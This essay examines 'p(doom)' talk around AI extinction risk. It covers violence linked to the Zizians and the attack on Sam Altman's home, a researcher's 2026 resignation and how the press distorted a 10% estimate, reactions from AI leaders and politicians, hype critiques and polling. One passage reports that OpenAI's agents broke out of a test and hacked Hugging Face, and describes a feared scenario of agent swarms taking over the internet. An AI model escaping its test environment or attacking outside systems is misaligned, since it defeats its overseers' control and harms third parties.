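The wider community lacks several features people usually associate with a cult. Yudkowsky has stayed out of most efforts to organise it, discourages social isolation and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Members can leave without losing their jobs or friends, although this is probably harder for someone who works in AI safety and lives with colleagues.

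One interviewee suggested that rationalists aren't more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about, because their abuse and violence come with unusual philosophical justifications. Some critics reply that half a dozen dysfunctional groups is far more than expected for a community of that size. Nobody has the figures to settle this. If the community has 5,000 members, six groups is more than one per thousand people, but if it includes everyone who regularly reads LessWrong, the rate could be many times lower. Researchers would also need an equally careful count for other communities, which would be hard to get because most don't have members who write long articles about their cults.

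Even if the rate is high, the ideas may not be the cause. People who distrust experts and want to work everything out for themselves are more likely to become rationalists, and they might have joined strange groups anyway. Brennan's interviewees mostly disagreed, and insisted that the groups went wrong mainly because of their beliefs.

Brennan advises the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and not to treat people as uncool if they can't get one. Brennan also recommends teaching "ethical injunctions", which are things, such as murder, that people should refuse to do even when they have a very good argument for doing them.

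### Documented violence

Authorities have linked the Zizians to six deaths, according to the Associated Press report *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (WHYY, 2026). One member died during an attack on a landlord in California in 2022, and the landlord was killed in January 2025. A member's parents were shot dead in Pennsylvania in December 2022, and a shootout in Vermont in January 2025 killed a border agent and another member. In early 2026, seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial, and nobody had been charged over the deaths in Pennsylvania. The US Department of Justice is seeking the death penalty against the woman accused of murdering the border agent. She has pleaded not guilty.

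The *Washington Examiner* attributed these crimes to fear of AI, though the victims were not people who built AI. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, described a group with "one shared mission", to stop the rise of AI. But the Associated Press reported that members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI.

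Brennan traces the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions. The Zizians took it to mean that they should always escalate when someone threatened them, and had argued for this for years before anyone died. The man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with the group's apparent leader beyond reading her blog, so pressure from other members can't easily explain what he is alleged to have done. But Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner workings is speculative, because there are no former members to interview.

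The attack on Sam Altman has a much more direct connection to p(doom). At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco home and set fire to an outside gate. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, and that authorities say he travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) cites court documents showing that he had written about "our impending extinction". *Fortune* called him an "AI doomer" in its headline. His mental health may also be relevant, since new details about it emerged at a July hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

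Organisations that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

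He had, however, joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages there and never attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people who act alone have nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, and the moderators' warning is a small example of urging restraint. If the suspect is guilty, the warning wasn't enough to stop him, though he had hardly taken part in the movement.

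About ten people are suspects in these two cases or died as members of the Zizians. Nearly 1,600 researchers in the AI Impacts survey took the danger seriously, and many more people outside the field share their fear. Violence is therefore very rare among people who think AI could be catastrophic, though the belief could still have helped push a few of them towards it. Yudkowsky's argument against desperate schemes applies to both cases.

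### People who change their numbers

Most people who state a p(doom) show little sign of treating it as part of their identity. Paul Christiano expected his own figure to change from day to day, and Dan Hendrycks and David Dalrymple have publicly changed theirs a lot, in opposite directions. But these are well-known researchers who can safely disagree with their friends, and a junior person looking for a first job in AI safety may feel less free to do so.

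The estimates that thousands of researchers gave AI Impacts are better evidence, because people can't impress anyone with their answers to a confidential survey. Those estimates may still be wrong, but probably not because the researchers wanted to belong.

A shared vocabulary also helps a community function. In his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah needed only a few words to explain why a disagreement mattered. Someone who has worried alone about AI may also be relieved to find others who know what the term means. King accepts that in-group signals can make people feel at home, but he objects to turning a factual question into one.

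Research on these communities has mostly addressed questions other than identity. Beth Singler looked for religious ideas among transhumanists and on LessWrong, and Zhu and colleagues looked for emotions in Reddit posts. Severin Field found two clusters of opinion among AI experts, which could be two groups that people identify with or simply two sets of beliefs that tend to occur together. None of these researchers tested whether people who announce a p(doom) become less willing to change it.

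Such a test would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask a few hundred people for an estimate, have a random half post theirs under their own names, and then show everyone the same new evidence. If Yudkowsky is right, those who posted their estimates should change them less. Researchers could also ask people for their p(doom) once in private and once in front of colleagues, to see whether their answers shift towards their colleagues' views.

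Meanwhile, people can try talking about something other than the number. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread described a stalled argument about the value of free speech. Once the commenter suggested specific mechanisms for social media, both people quickly agreed on what to do.

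## What the two framings do to public debate

Most people who heard about p(doom) in September 2026 belonged to none of these camps and heard about it because a researcher resigned. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that executives who sound calm in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

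Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave one when he replied that Coxon was right: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

### How the number changed as it spread

By the next day, Coxon's post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Associated Press story carried by PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), gave the figure as more than 100 million people, though one person can account for many views.

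Axios thought Hubinger's reply made the warning far more explosive. It probably did, because he still worked at the company and ran the team responsible for the problem. It is less clear that the percentage itself made the difference, because the Associated Press story left it out and Coxon's post didn't contain one.

Several outlets changed the claim as they repeated it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which wasn't in his post. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year deadline to Coxon, who had written about the end of the decade. The headline also called Coxon a safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from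 huge amounts of data. Red Hot Cyber quoted Hubinger as thinking that "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade", which implies that the risk is still below 10% and will rise. Hubinger meant that the risk is already above 10% and that people might die within the decade.

In a later post, Hubinger explained that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems build better versions of themselves. This was the most important point that readers could miss. Many articles did report it. The Sky News story that Gaydio carried includes it in the second sentence, and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* includes it further down. But the headlines didn't mention it, and someone who read only those could easily think that Hubinger was talking about the chatbot on their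 phone.

Reporters also had to explain what sort of number this was. Scribner told readers that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, but also asked "What are the odds of p(doom)?", which treats the probability as if it were the catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* noted that the figure was slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. Stanciuc (2026) was more careful, pointing out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the number was a personal estimate.

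Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared it with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher gave 10% when asked about humans losing control of AI. The comparison is imperfect because the survey question had no deadline. A researcher could give 10% while expecting the danger to come a century from now.

Axios best explained why insiders and the public reacted so differently. Inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but the public compares it with the risks they accept from aeroplanes and medicines. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. The public's reaction seems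 reasonable to me. If Hubinger's uncertainty is that large, it is a reason for caution whether or not the 10% is exact.

### What leaders and politicians said next

On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who had published several estimates in 2023, backed the warning without giving a new estimate. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to turn out safe.

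Three days later, the heads of the biggest AI companies called for slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

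News agencies quoted a warning from Amodei's essay that was much more specific than a p(doom). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People can debate and prepare for that scenario in a way that they can't with only a p(doom) of 10%.

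ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the leaders' agreement "came after" Coxon's resignation, but does not say that Hubinger's number caused it. Much of the shift was already under way. Anthropic had called for a slowdown or suspension in June, more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and Altman had said late that month that developers might have to hold back. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over "the last few months". The posts may have affected the timing of the leaders' statements more than their opinions.

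Politicians responded in very different ways. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Bernie Sanders, who had advocated a ban on superintelligence since before Coxon resigned, said he would soon introduce one. But a senior Democrat who spoke anonymously said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Isaac King expected general audiences to react this way, though here it seems to have been a minority view among Democrats.

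On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johnson signalled the recess would go ahead. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", and said he wanted to stay ahead of China.

The clearest political use of Hubinger's comments on social media was in Britain. Within a day, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, had cited them as evidence in a letter asking for an international treaty on AI. He addressed the letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD.

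### The hopeful word

Company leaders who want to sound hopeful are more likely to talk about the singularity. Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected AI systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do useful work in the real world to follow in 2027. He thought the change would feel manageable to people living through it because each wonder would soon become routine. He also expected that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

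An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. Nothing that crosses it can come back, and nobody outside can see in. Altman kept the idea that there is no way back. But he went on to describe life on the other side, so he dropped the idea that nobody can see in, which was Vinge's main point.

Altman's essay does mention the danger. He wrote that people must first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Good set a similar condition in 1965, that the machine be docile. But Altman's essay gives no probability of failure, so a reader can't tell from it how worried he was.

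Musk used the word in a similar way in January 2026, when he wrote on X that "we have entered the Singularity", and Altman said much the same in July. Neither was announcing a disaster. Yet Musk has also put his p(doom) at around 20%, so the same person can give very different impressions with the two expressions.

The process that frightened people in September 2026 was largely the one Altman had welcomed in his essay, where he called the help that AI was already giving AI researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". By that September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and he favoured binding rules to slow everyone down. Altman's tone had changed too. Scribner quotes him as telling Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which is closer to what Vinge meant by "singularity".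 So leaders now tend to call an intelligence explosion "recursive self-improvement" when they warn about it, and "singularity" only when they are hopeful about it.

Both expressions can make it sound as if nobody is choosing the future. Saying that the takeoff has started suggests that nothing is left to decide, and a p(doom) given on its own has the same fault, as Yudkowsky complained. Amodei used neither expression when he argued for slowing down. But in January he had called the coming period a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that reminded him of religion or science fiction.

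Whether "singularity" actually reassures anyone is unclear, since the Americans whom Coelho and colleagues surveyed were slightly more afraid of it than hopeful.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often complain that p(doom) distracts people from what AI is doing now. Shendruk makes this case with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of harm or near harm. In one, scammers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. In *P(doom)* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher doubts that AI will cause extinction and worries much more about what it does to people and how much power two American companies have.

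The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in three University of Zurich experiments with 10,800 participants in all, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. Some people saw headlines about catastrophic risks, some about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and some about benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms.

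This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. But the researchers measured opinions soon after a single reading, so the result can't show what happens after months of such headlines. It also provides little evidence about newspapers and governments, because a front page has room for only one main story and a legislature has a limited number of days, even if a voter can worry about two things at once.

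Solender reports that in September the US House of Representatives was due to sit for only four more days before the November election, and that Johnson planned a vote on a bill narrowly about data centres. In the week when extinction was getting the most attention, the AI bill on the timetable was about a present concern. This is only one case, and Johnson might have chosen the same bill without the talk of extinction. To test the complaint properly, researchers could count hearings, bills and news stories about fraud, bias and jobs before and after a burst of talk about extinction.

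A different worry is that fear leads to bad laws. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" and argue that governments could use existing laws instead. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't address this worry, because people can be worried about the right things and still support a poorly written bill.

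### Whether the warnings help the companies

Many critics think AI companies benefit from sounding dangerous. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as companies prepare to sell shares (PinkNews, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Anthropic was then weeks away from a planned stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion.

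An investor who believed Hubinger might value Anthropic's shares about a tenth lower to allow for the risk of extinction. But if the investor also concluded from the warning that Anthropic might soon build a machine that could do almost any job, the shares could seem worth several times as much.

The second charge is about regulation. Big companies can usually afford expensive safety rules and small rivals often can't. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Wimbish and Dayen say the companies' plan to coordinate resembles a cartel, and suggest that the companies may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money.

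Anthropic immediately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as its staff, and Altman said OpenAI would too. This only partly answers Sacks, because a company can let inspectors in without slowing down. Ronacher also objects that METR, the evaluator he expects to do the work, has strong ties to both companies.

The critics' case is weakest when it treats the people who gave the warnings as salesmen. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic and left the industry. Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem, which would be an unusual way to promote a company. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Wimbish and Dayen's theory about money could explain that delay, but it could also explain a decision to sell shares, so it is hard to test. Axios reporters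 talked to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened, though Axios admitted that the warnings were vague and impossible to check.

Some critics wanted more evidence than sincerity. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for not sharing emails or screenshots, or describing a specific time when leaders ignored a warning sign. That is a fair criticism of his claim that the companies are irresponsible, but it applies less to Hubinger's estimate, since no email could prove a probability. The computer scientist Cal Newport attacked the rhetoric itself as "anti-humanist" and tried to explain in plain terms what kind of program the Anthropic staff had in mind.

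The companies' opponents can also use the warnings against them. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their ban in September, but it has not become law. Nolan notes that companies must tell investors about serious risks before selling shares, so a p(doom) stated on a podcast may have to appear in a legal document.

None of this rules out the hype argument, because a company can gain from a warning in one way and lose in another. A mild law that the companies help write might benefit them, while a ban on superintelligence would take away the product many of their investors are betting on. The strongest version of the argument is therefore about which rules the companies support, which people can examine without deciding whether anyone is truly afraid.

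### What the public thinks

In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. These answers can't be read as estimates of p(doom), because someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but would be terrible might reasonably say "very concerned".

The gap between political groups has since grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures for the share who are concerned:

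| | 2023 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The comparison covers three years, so it doesn't show how much Coxon and Hubinger contributed. AI improved enormously over that time, and the presidency changed hands. But if better AI were the whole explanation, conservatives' concern should have risen too. AI risk may be becoming a partisan issue, which would make it harder for either side to change its mind.

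Polls in the weeks after the resignation found widespread worry. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public wants AI development to slow down but not stop, roughly what Amodei had asked for.

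Worry on this scale doesn't necessarily affect how people vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, before the summer's hacking incidents became public. 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and about 2% did both. "Don't care" is too strong, because people can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. Still, it's hard to believe that a quarter of voters had fully taken in what they told the pollster. Some may have been agreeing with a familiar idea from films, or thinking of extinction in the distant future.

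### Numbers and words

These polls don't show whether people find a percentage more alarming than a sentence, but research on how people read climate reports gives some idea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed phrases for probabilities, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took such phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and understood them better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

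If people read warnings about AI in the same way, a scientist who calls extinction "very unlikely" may leave them thinking it is more likely than the scientist does. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI extinction. An easy way to do it would be to show some people Hubinger's post as he wrote it and others a version with a phrase in place of the number.

The choice of phrase would matter. On the IPCC's scale, any probability up to 33% counts as "unlikely". If Hubinger's estimate is between 10% and 33%, he could have expressed the same belief by writing that AI is unlikely to kill everyone in the next ten years.
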